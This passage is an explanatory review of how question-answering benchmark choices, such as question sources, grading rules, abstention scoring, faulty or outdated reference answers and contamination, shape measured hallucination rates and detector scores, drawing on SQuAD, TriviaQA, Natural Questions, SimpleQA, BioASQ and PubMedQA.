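# How benchmark design affects measured hallucination and answer reliability in question-answering models

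## What a hallucination score measures

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with stored answers. Researchers compare a language model's replies with the stored answers and report how often the model was right. Many benchmarks now also measure hallucination, which means fluent answers that are false or that the text supplied to the model does not support. Researchers usually report the result as a single percentage. Two evaluators can get quite different percentages from the same model because each decides which questions to ask, what text to supply, who marks the replies and how to score questions the model declines to answer.

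A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of existing writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the model produces plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining would lead to some false answers even if every sentence in the training text were true. For example, no pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model cannot infer a birthday that rarely appeared in its training text. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays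 wrong. Capitals of countries appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. An evaluator who asked only about capitals would therefore rate a model as much more reliable than an evaluator who asked only about birthdays would.

### One question, from prompt to score

One benchmark item pairs the question "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" with the reference answer "Portugal", against which a grader marks the model's reply. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put this question to Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, with the instruction to "Answer the following question in a single brief but complete sentence". The test was closed-book, meaning that the prompt contained no encyclopedia article or other source passage and the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The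 model replied "Portugal".

The next step is to decide whether the reply is correct. A computer can compare two single words letter by letter, but most replies in this experiment were whole sentences, and a sentence about Portuguese music shares little text with a one-word reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a second language model, GPT-4, as the grader. They gave it the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked for a yes or no on whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question. They also checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. For "Portugal" the verdict is easy. The experiment used 400 test questions from each question set, so each yes adds a quarter of a percentage point to the model's accuracy, which is the share of all questions it answers correctly.

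The correct answer was Portugal, so the grader would have rejected "Spain" and should also reject "I don't know". The second reply is an abstention, which a yes-or-no grader counts the same as a false statement. This had little effect in 2024, because the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested on these questions seldom refused to answer. Some later models refuse often, so *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained.

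Scoring false answers and abstentions separately can change how two models compare. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test whose questions come from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions in 38.8% of replies, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. But their hallucination rates, here the share of all replies that were false, were 30.0% for Llama and 58.7% for Gemma. The gap comes from abstention: by subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. Whether Llama is the better model depends on how harmful a false answer is, and a user who needs an answer to every question may not want a model that declines nearly a third of them.

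### False answers and unsupported answers

Suppose the evaluator now places a short passage above the fado question, and the passage wrongly states that fado is the national music of Spain. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source passage. The answer "Portugal" is therefore factual but not faithful, while "Spain" is faithful but false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test for hallucination, allows for both kinds of mismatch.

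*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains summaries in which human experts marked hallucinations, judging only whether each summary was faithful to its source passage. Under this definition, if the passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though it is factually correct. The rule makes sense for a tool that summarises contracts or patient records, where the reader wants to know what the document contains. For a general question-answering service, it would penalise correct answers that contradict the source.

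The word "hallucination" has for some time meant both unfaithfulness to a source and falsehood. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for statements that the document did not support. Once models began to answer questions without a document, there was no source to check the answers against, and the meaning drifted towards falsehood. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may well call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on open questions will not. They propose that evaluators state which body of facts counts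 as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose a third standard, the model's own training data. By this standard, a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training text has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. They draw the distinction because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure can reduce hallucination but adds no knowledge. Evaluators can seldom inspect what a model learned from, so Bang and colleagues take their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Kalai and colleagues instead use "hallucination" to mean "confident, plausible falsehoods", wherever they come from. Because researchers have not agreed on a definition, a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret until one knows whether it counts false answers or unsupported ones.

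### Errors that change and errors that stay

Some wrong answers change when the evaluator asks the question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes when picking words. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. An evaluator who asked only once would have recorded a success or a failure by chance.

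A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues treat such errors separately from confabulation because the mechanism differs. In the fado example, all the further answers they sampled named Portugal. If they had all named Spain, the model would have appeared just as confident, and asking again would not have exposed the error.

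Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question. If all 16 meant the same thing, they labelled the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. On a set of science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The procedure does not identify the cause of an error. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible sources, but they did not test either. An ordinary hallucination rate does not separate the two types of error, since it counts a wrong answer once whether or not the model would repeat it.

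### Scoring a model and scoring a detector

Researchers report two different quantities as measures of hallucination. One is how often a model answers wrongly, and the other is how well a detector, a method that flags answers likely to be wrong, identifies the wrong answers. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a paper reports both as numbers between 0 and 100.

The first quantity is a share, and its meaning depends on what the evaluator divides by. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that got 50 of 100 questions right, got 2 wrong and abstained on 48 would score 4%, although it answered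 only 2% of the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same test, 68%.

A detector usually relies on a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is right. The detector of Farquhar and colleagues samples ten answers to a question, groups them by meaning and computes how widely they are spread over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. This entropy is zero when all ten answers name Portugal, which the detector treats as high confidence, and large when the answers give ten different birthdays.

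Hallucination detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for a simpler measure that also changes when answers differ only in wording.

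The figure 0.790 does not measure how often the models were wrong. A model could get 90 out of 100 questions wrong and still have a perfect detector, if its 10 right answers all received higher confidence scores than the 90 wrong ones. Another model could get only 5 wrong and have a detector that does no better than chance.

*FaithBench* reports both quantities for GPT-4o. When writing summaries, GPT-4o produced hallucinations that the experts labelled unwanted or questionable in 52.5% of cases. When detecting hallucinations in summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 56.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and sound summaries, so random guessing would score 50%. The two figures are close but measure unrelated things, and a lower value is better only for the first. Neither describes GPT-4o in general, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries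 on which existing detectors disagreed.

A detector's score also depends on which errors the test contains. Tan and colleagues ran semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. With the same model and source of questions, its AUROC was 0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.52 when they were all self-consistent. This drop is expected because the method looks for disagreement between answers, and Farquhar and colleagues had warned that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Their score of 0.790 comes from tests that contain both types of error, so it probably understates how well the method catches confabulations and overstates how well it catches other errors. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a detector's score describes the detector and the benchmark as a pair. Scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the questions, labels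 and marking methods are similar enough.

### The choices an evaluator makes

An evaluator who wants either number has to settle eight matters, roughly in this order:

1. The questions largely determine how many answers will be wrong, because a model that knows every capital may know very few birthdays.
2. Adding a source passage can raise accuracy sharply, and it may also replace the facts of the world with the passage as the standard of truth.
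3. The answer format affects how often a lucky guess succeeds and how many separate claims a reply contains that could be false.
4. A strict grader and a lenient one can give the same reply opposite marks, for instance when the model names a year and the reference answer is a full date.
5. The rule for counting abstentions decides whether a cautious model ranks above or below one that always guesses.
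6. Repeating each question exposes confabulations, which a single attempt cannot tell apart from stable errors.
7. The choice of confidence score changes which wrong answers a detector catches and which it lets through.
8. Combining several benchmarks can reorder the models or detectors under comparison, since each test gives weight to different errors.

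## Choosing general-knowledge and reading-comprehension questions

An evaluator can write new questions or take them from a public set. Farquhar and colleagues took general questions from SQuAD 1.1, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and asked them all closed-book. The researchers who built those sets had planned tests in which a model could read or search for text containing the answer. They also got their questions from very different people, which affects how hard the questions are without the text.

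### Who wrote the questions

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to test reading comprehension, the ability to answer questions about a given text. They drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 top-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph while looking at it. For each question, they highlighted the words in the paragraph that served as the reference answer. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. When the model also sees the paragraph, a SQuAD item measures whether it can find the continuous stretch of words that answers the question, which takes little knowledge of the subject.

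For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 existing question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for documents containing the answers. The reference answer therefore comes from the quiz writer. The documents are less dependable. A human annotator found that they contained enough facts to answer the question in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web.

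Quiz writers know the answers to their questions and like to give clues. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Joshi and colleagues point out that the last clue is enough to identify Brigham Young. In a closed-book test, TriviaQA measures how well a model recalls trivia when given more hints than most users would provide.

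*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from Google searches, keeping queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short period. An annotator received each query with one Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked a long answer (usually a paragraph) and a short answer, or recorded that the page had none. The set has 307,373 training examples, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing. Annotators found a short answer or a yes or no for only 36% of the examples. The questions came from people who did not know the answers, and the annotators could only guess what those people had meant.

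NQ-Open is the short-answer part of *Natural Questions*. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) discarded the Wikipedia pages and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. The rule keeps "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" but excludes a query about why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R", which has no short answer in *Natural Questions*. NQ-Open therefore measures how well a model answers the brief factual questions that people put to a search engine, and leaves out those that need an explanation.

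### Asking a SQuAD question without its paragraph

SQuAD includes the question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The worker who wrote it was looking at a paragraph that lists David Bevington among one university's current staff. Without that paragraph, the question doesn't specify the university or the date that "currently" refers to, and many people would fit. If a model names a Shakespeare scholar at another university, the grader will mark a true answer wrong. A model that asks which university the user means will also fail if the grader can only mark responses right or wrong.

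Rajpurkar and colleagues used this question to illustrate a difference in sentence structure between question and passage, and did not count it as ambiguous. They classed 6.1% of the 192 items they examined by hand as ambiguous, either because they disagreed with the worker's answer or because the question had no unique answer. They judged every item with the passage in view, so the figure does not cover questions that become unclear when an evaluator removes the passage.

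Lee and colleagues give another example, a question asking which AAA motoring club, apart from the one in Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". The question does not explain which divide. They advised researchers to stop using SQuAD for systems that must find their own evidence, but for a separate reason. Its questions come from only 536 articles, about 200 per article, so they are far from independent of one another.

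An evaluator can find unclear questions by reading them without the paragraphs. Leaving these questions in a closed-book test raises the hallucination rate (here, the share of all questions the model answers wrongly), even if the model knows every fact in the paragraphs.

### Selecting questions that models get wrong

By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to separate the best models, according to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to be harder. Human trainers wrote each question and then checked replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the replies was wrong, the trainer had to replace the question. A second trainer independently answered each remaining question, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two trainers'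 answers matched.

The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions discarded those that all four test models answered correctly, so the remaining questions are obscure. One asks for the day the US recording industry certified Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" gold. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. Because the easier questions were removed, that figure is useful for tracking progress on hard questions but does not estimate how often GPT-4o misleads an ordinary user.

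Selecting questions that one model missed can also distort its comparison with another. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 draft questions correctly, and an evaluator keeps only the 20 that A missed. If A repeats its answers, it scores 0 out of 20. If B's mistakes are spread randomly across the draft questions, B should get about 16 of the 20 right. The models would then score about 80 percentage points apart, even though they were equally accurate on the full draft set. If both models had missed the same 20 questions, both would score 0 and the comparison would still be fair. The distortion is therefore smaller when the models share more of their errors. It also shrinks if A confabulates, since A will then get some of the 20 right on a second attempt.

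Wei and colleagues knew of the risk and checked for it with Anthropic's Claude models, which had played no part in selecting the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. The researchers concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general. This result is good evidence against a bias as extreme as the one in the example, but it cannot rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows how the two models would have compared on the discarded draft questions.

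A team at Google revised the set a year later. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers:

- They allowed only one question per source document, which left 3,095, and then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that happened not to know these could lose 2.7 points at once.
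- They dropped questions whose sources were on websites that restrict the use of their content by AI developers. This left 1,855.
- They balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218. Almost a third of the original answers were dates.
- They compared the reference answers with other sources, corrected some, and removed questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. This left 1,073.
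- They discarded 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to keep the test difficult.

They also rewrote numerical reference answers to include an acceptable range. A model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 had failed because the reference answer was 8,282. The same answer passes under the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show how much the last steps matter. Haas and colleagues used an F1-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Checking the sources and adding the ranges raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4, and removing the 73 easy questions lowered it to 55.6. The model stayed the same, and a reader who saw only the first and last scores would miss two changes that largely cancel out.

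These changes did not cancel out for every model. The table gives F1-scores under the same grader, with the SimpleQA column calculated from the differences Haas and colleagues report.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 falls from just above DeepSeek R1 to five points below it, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini also swap places. Selecting harder questions may partly explain these changes. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 3.5 to 4.4 points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, and the mix of topics also changed, so the table does not show how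 much selection contributed.

*FACTS Parametric*, a closed-book test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), started with questions that interest real users, but its developers then kept only those that were still difficult for models. An evaluator who wants an error rate for everyday use needs a sample of questions drawn before any such filtering.

### Wrong, incomplete and outdated reference answers

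To estimate how many SimpleQA items were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. The automatic grader rejected 56 of the answers. They found that 15 of these rejections were due to grader errors, 13 to trainer errors, and 28 to faulty items, which gives an estimated error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, or two answers were correct. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

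Haas and colleagues removed far more, eliminating 145 of the 1,218 questions left when they compared sources, or 12%. Their criteria were different, but selecting difficult questions could also have raised the share of faulty ones, because a correct reply is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly. An evaluator who keeps only the questions the model appears to get wrong will keep 194 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 3% to about 13%.

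A wrong reference answer usually raises the measured hallucination rate, because the grader rejects correct replies. Three percentage points of such errors make little difference for GPT-4o, which had 60.8% of all questions marked wrong. For a model with 5% marked wrong, they could account for more than half of the apparent hallucinations. A wrong reference answer lowers the measured rate when the model has learned the same mistake, because the grader accepts a false answer. Evaluators can look for wrong reference answers by having another person answer a sample of the questions, or by comparing the reference answers with those of models that can search the web, as Haas and colleagues did.

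The stored answers in *Natural Questions* came from annotators who spent an average of 80 seconds on each example. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. They counted an answer as wrong if they saw no convincing evidence for it. One debatable answer names Yuri Gagarin as the first person to see Earth from space. The experts thought this likely, but the passage did not establish that his capsule had a window.

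A reference answer can also be right but incomplete. When 25 annotators answered "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", they gave 11 distinct correct answers, ranging from "lungs" to a description of the valve and arteries on the way. A benchmark that stores only one of these may reject the others, which raises the measured hallucination rate. TriviaQA has this problem less because it stores many alternative names for each answer. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 13.7 accepted answers per TriviaQA question and 1.2 per NQ-Open question. A lenient grader can make up for some missing alternatives. Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong will show whether correct answers are still being rejected.

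Other reference answers were correct when written but are now outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 question set that still lists China as the most populous country, where the answer is now India. The study used a language model to identify time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. In *Natural Questions*, 10.19% of questions were time-sensitive and 24.19% of those had outdated answers, which works out to about 2.5% of the whole set. In TriviaQA, 2.22% were time-sensitive and 37.05% of those had outdated answers, or about 0.8% of the whole set. These figures are estimates, since the search results were accurate in about 90% of the cases that people checked.

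Outdated benchmark answers penalise models whose knowledge is current. On the time-sensitive part of *Natural Questions*, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that conflicted with the benchmark's answer in 24% of cases, compared with 10% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Over the whole set, this adds about 2.5 points to GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate and 1 point to Llama's. A model with older knowledge can score better by giving the outdated answer. An evaluator can search the questions for words such as "current" and "latest", check who holds each office or record today, or accept only questions whose answers should not change, as Wei and colleagues did.

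### Questions with more than one answer

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found two answers in Wikipedia to the question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A benchmark that stores only the second date will count the first as a hallucination, even though it is true.

Min and colleagues asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions. The annotators found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause was an unclear reference to an event (39%). In 23%, it was unclear which person or thing the question was about. For example, "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could refer to either of two American football players,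 Clay Matthews Jr., who has 69.5, or Clay Matthews III, who has 91.5.

The original annotators were told to reject ambiguous questions, but they had to decide before seeing the Wikipedia page, and many ambiguities appear only after some research. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are visibly incomplete, such as "Who won?", from those that only someone who knows something about the subject would recognise as ambiguous. The SQuAD question about the Shakespeare scholar is visibly incomplete, so an evaluator can catch it by reading. The Harry Potter question is harder to catch because someone has to look for a second answer.

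An easier way to spot questions that may be ambiguous is to check whether annotators disagree. On the NQ-Open test questions, pairs of annotators gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time, and Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity. Some of the disagreement must also come from wording, since they compared the answers as strings of text. Ambiguity raises the measured hallucination rate whenever a model's answer fits a valid reading of the question but is missing from the benchmark's accepted answers. It can also mislead a detector that checks whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked, because a model that alternates between the two film dates appears uncertain although both dates are true.

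### Questions the model has seen before

Researchers usually divide a question set into a training part that a system may learn from and a test part. In the sets that Lewis and colleagues examined, earlier researchers had made this division at random, and no question appeared word for word in both parts. Lewis and colleagues checked 1,000 test questions from each set by hand and found that 32.5% in NQ-Open and 33.6% in TriviaQA had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training part. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appeared in the training part as "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

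They then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. The table shows the percentage of NQ-Open questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | Answer not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
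| Fusion-in-Decoder, with Wikipedia search | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last system can only give answers that appear in its training questions, yet it matched BART, a language model trained on the same data. Overlap between the training and test questions lowers the measured hallucination rate. T5-11B got 63% of all questions wrong, but 91% of those whose answers did not appear in the training part. Not all of this gap comes from memorising, because answers missing from the training part tend to be less common and therefore harder. An evaluator can detect the overlap by searching the training part for questions with the same answer and comparing the wording by hand, and can then report separate scores for questions with and without overlap.

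General-purpose models raise a similar problem on a larger scale, since their pretraining text may contain the test itself, which researchers call contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched three large text collections for items from 24 widely used benchmarks and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the benchmarks. A closed-book test is meant to measure what a model retained from training, so training on the relevant Wikipedia article is acceptable. But if the training text included the question together with its reference answer, the model can repeat that answer without being able to use the fact in any other form. It will even get credit for doing so when the reference answer is wrong.

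Contamination makes the measured hallucination rate lower than it would be on new questions of the same difficulty. If the pretraining text is public, an evaluator can search it for the test questions, though an exact search will miss paraphrases like the one about *A Goofy Movie*. Otherwise, the evaluator can write new questions about the same kinds of fact and check whether the model does noticeably worse on them.

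## Choosing biomedical questions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their models on questions from BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering. One question is "What is the function of the stard10 protein?", and the reference answer is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, which carries fats. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B's answer was that the protein inhibits mTOR, a signalling pathway. Its further answers gave the protein a role in the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and the breakdown of fats in the liver. A reader without training in cell biology could not tell which of these answers comes closest. Specialists have to write biomedical questions and often mark the answers too, whereas most people can check a trivia answer in an encyclopedia.

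### How BioASQ experts write and score questions

BioASQ began as an EU-funded project. Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues (2015), in *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*, describe the first competition, held in 2013. Ten senior researchers from European universities, hospitals and institutes wrote 29 practice questions and 282 test questions. The 2026 round had 280 new test questions and 5,729 older ones for training, according to Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*. Each question has one of four types:

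- Yes/no: "Is miR-21 related to carcinogenesis?" (miR-21 is a small RNA molecule, and the answer is yes.)
- Factoid, which asks for one named thing: "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?"
- List: "Which human genes are more commonly related to craniosynostosis?" (This is a condition in which the bones of a baby's skull fuse too early.)
- Summary, which needs a paragraph: "What is the mechanism of action of abiraterone?"

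*BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how an expert writes each item. The expert writes a question that arose in their own work, then searches PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, and picks enough articles to answer it. The expert then marks snippets in those articles, each made up of one or more consecutive whole sentences that answer the question fully or in part. Next, the expert writes an exact answer (a yes or no, a name or a list of names) and an ideal answer, which is a paragraph that another specialist would find satisfactory. Summary questions have only an ideal answer. Both answers must be based on the snippets, and the expert may not add anything from personal experience.

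BioASQ's experts avoid controversial questions and discard any that can't be answered adequately from the literature. This makes the reference answers more dependable, but it also removes questions where the right answer is that nobody knows yet. A model could therefore do well on BioASQ and still invent answers when the medical evidence is insufficient.

In the first six years, a second expert independently answered a small subset of the questions. The two experts often chose different articles and snippets but rated each other's paragraphs highly. Evaluators can therefore trust the answers more than the list of supporting articles, and a model that cites a paper not on the list may well be right.

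The official measure depends on the type of question. For lists it is F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's items that are in the reference list) with recall (the share of the reference list that the system found). In the craniosynostosis example that Tsatsaronis and colleagues print, the exact answer has six entries: MSX2, RECQL4, SOX6, FGFR1, FGFR2 and "FGFR". The ideal answer, a paragraph written by the expert, names FGFR3, FGFR1, FGFR2, MSX2 and NELL-1. A system that listed those five genes would match three entries, for a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/6 and an F1 of about 0.55. If the grader accepted "FGFR" as FGFR3, the F1 would be about 0.73. Some apparent errors on list questions may come from reference answers like this one.

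For yes/no questions, the organisers use macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "yes" and "no". For factoid questions, they use mean reciprocal rank. A system submits a ranked list of guesses and scores 1 if the right name comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. A system that always put a false name first and the right one second would score 0.5, so readers cannot infer a hallucination rate from this score. Experts mark the ideal answers by hand from 1 to 5 for recall, precision, repetition and readability.

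The table shows the best scores in the four batches of the 2026 round. In one phase, the systems received articles and snippets the experts had selected, and in the other, they had to find their own.

| Question type | Measure | With the experts' material | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Macro-F1 | 1.000 in every batch | 0.935 to 1.000 |
| Factoid | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.400 to 0.588 | 0.400 to 0.529 |
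| List | F1 | 0.361 to 0.654 | 0.234 to 0.484 |

The yes/no questions no longer separate the best systems. Each batch had only 11 to 21 of them, and the two scores below 1.000 are about what a system would get with one wrong answer. The organisers also picked the best of dozens of entries for each batch, so the table overstates what any one system would achieve across all the batches. The factoid and list scores are further below the maximum, but they are preliminary because the experts had not finished adding to the reference answers.

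Who writes the questions can also affect scores. The best score for finding relevant articles averaged 0.34 over the four batches in 2025 and 0.24 in 2026. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that new experts may partly explain the drop, since they wrote 64% of the 2026 questions and none of the training questions. If so, the systems may have been no worse than the year before.

### PubMedQA: did the study find an effect?

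Some research papers have a question as their title. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) turns such papers into a reading test. One of its questions is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The model receives the question with the paper's abstract, minus the conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. This abstract reports on 221 heart-surgery patients. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, followed the operation in 16% of those who had taken statins and 33% of the others, so the reference answer is yes.

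Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these items, but only one could read the paper's conclusion. They discussed every disagreement and dropped the items they could not settle. "Yes" means that the study's results point that way, even though the treatment will not help every patient. "Maybe" means that the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, or that only some of the treatments in the question work, not that the evidence is missing.

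PubMedQA's labels are 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a program that always answers "yes" is right 55.2% of the time. Its hallucination rate, as a share of all questions, would be 44.8%, which might look respectable beside a weak model's. But its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the three labels, is only 23.7%, because it scores 71.1% on "yes" (100% recall and 55.2% precision) and zero on "no" and "maybe". Evaluators who use PubMedQA should report this baseline, or at least the mix of answers the model gave.

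The trainee who could not see the conclusions reached 78.0% accuracy and 72.2% macro-F1, while the trainee who could see them reached 90.4% accuracy. Both figures may slightly overstate human skill, because each trainee helped decide the reference labels. The best model of 2019, a version of BioBERT (an early language model trained on biomedical text), scored 68.1%. Current models are far stronger than BioBERT, but a score well above 78% is hard to interpret. A model with such a score agrees with the labels more often than a medically trained reader of the same abstracts did, but some of that reader's disagreements with the labels may have been reasonable.

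The public leaderboard uses only 500 questions, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). At that size, a score near 78% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so a two-point gap between models is weak evidence that one is better.

Jin and colleagues sampled 200 PubMedQA questions and found that 96.5% required interpreting quantities in the abstract, most often to compare groups of patients. For 21% of the sample, the abstract gave the figures without explaining them in words. PubMedQA is therefore a better test of a model's ability to read a clinical study than of its medical knowledge.

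### Exam questions

MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing exams. MedMCQA comes from two Indian entrance exams, AIIMS and NEET-PG, and covers 21 subjects, including surgery, pediatrics and pharmacology. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a study of medical question answering, describes MedMCQA as a mixture of memorised facts and clinical scenarios. The model chooses from a short list of options and normally sees no source passage.

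Exam boards want answers that candidates cannot reasonably dispute, so most questions concern established knowledge. Marking needs no medical skill because the grader only compares letters. However, a model can reach the right letter by ruling out the others, and some researchers replace the right option to test whether the model detects that it is missing.

Exam questions can also be used without their answer options. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used MedicalQA, a set of MedQA and MedMCQA items converted into open-ended questions. MedicalQA was harder than TriviaQA and BioASQ for the four small models they tested, and the detectors' performance also varied between sets. The difficulty may come from the medical content, but it may also come from the conversion, since a question written for multiple choice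 can be vague without its options.

### One overdose in three designs

Benchmark design affects what an evaluator can learn from a question. One example from the first BioASQ competition is "Which drug should be used as an antidote in benzodiazepine overdose?" Benzodiazepines are sedatives such as diazepam, and the antidote is flumazenil.

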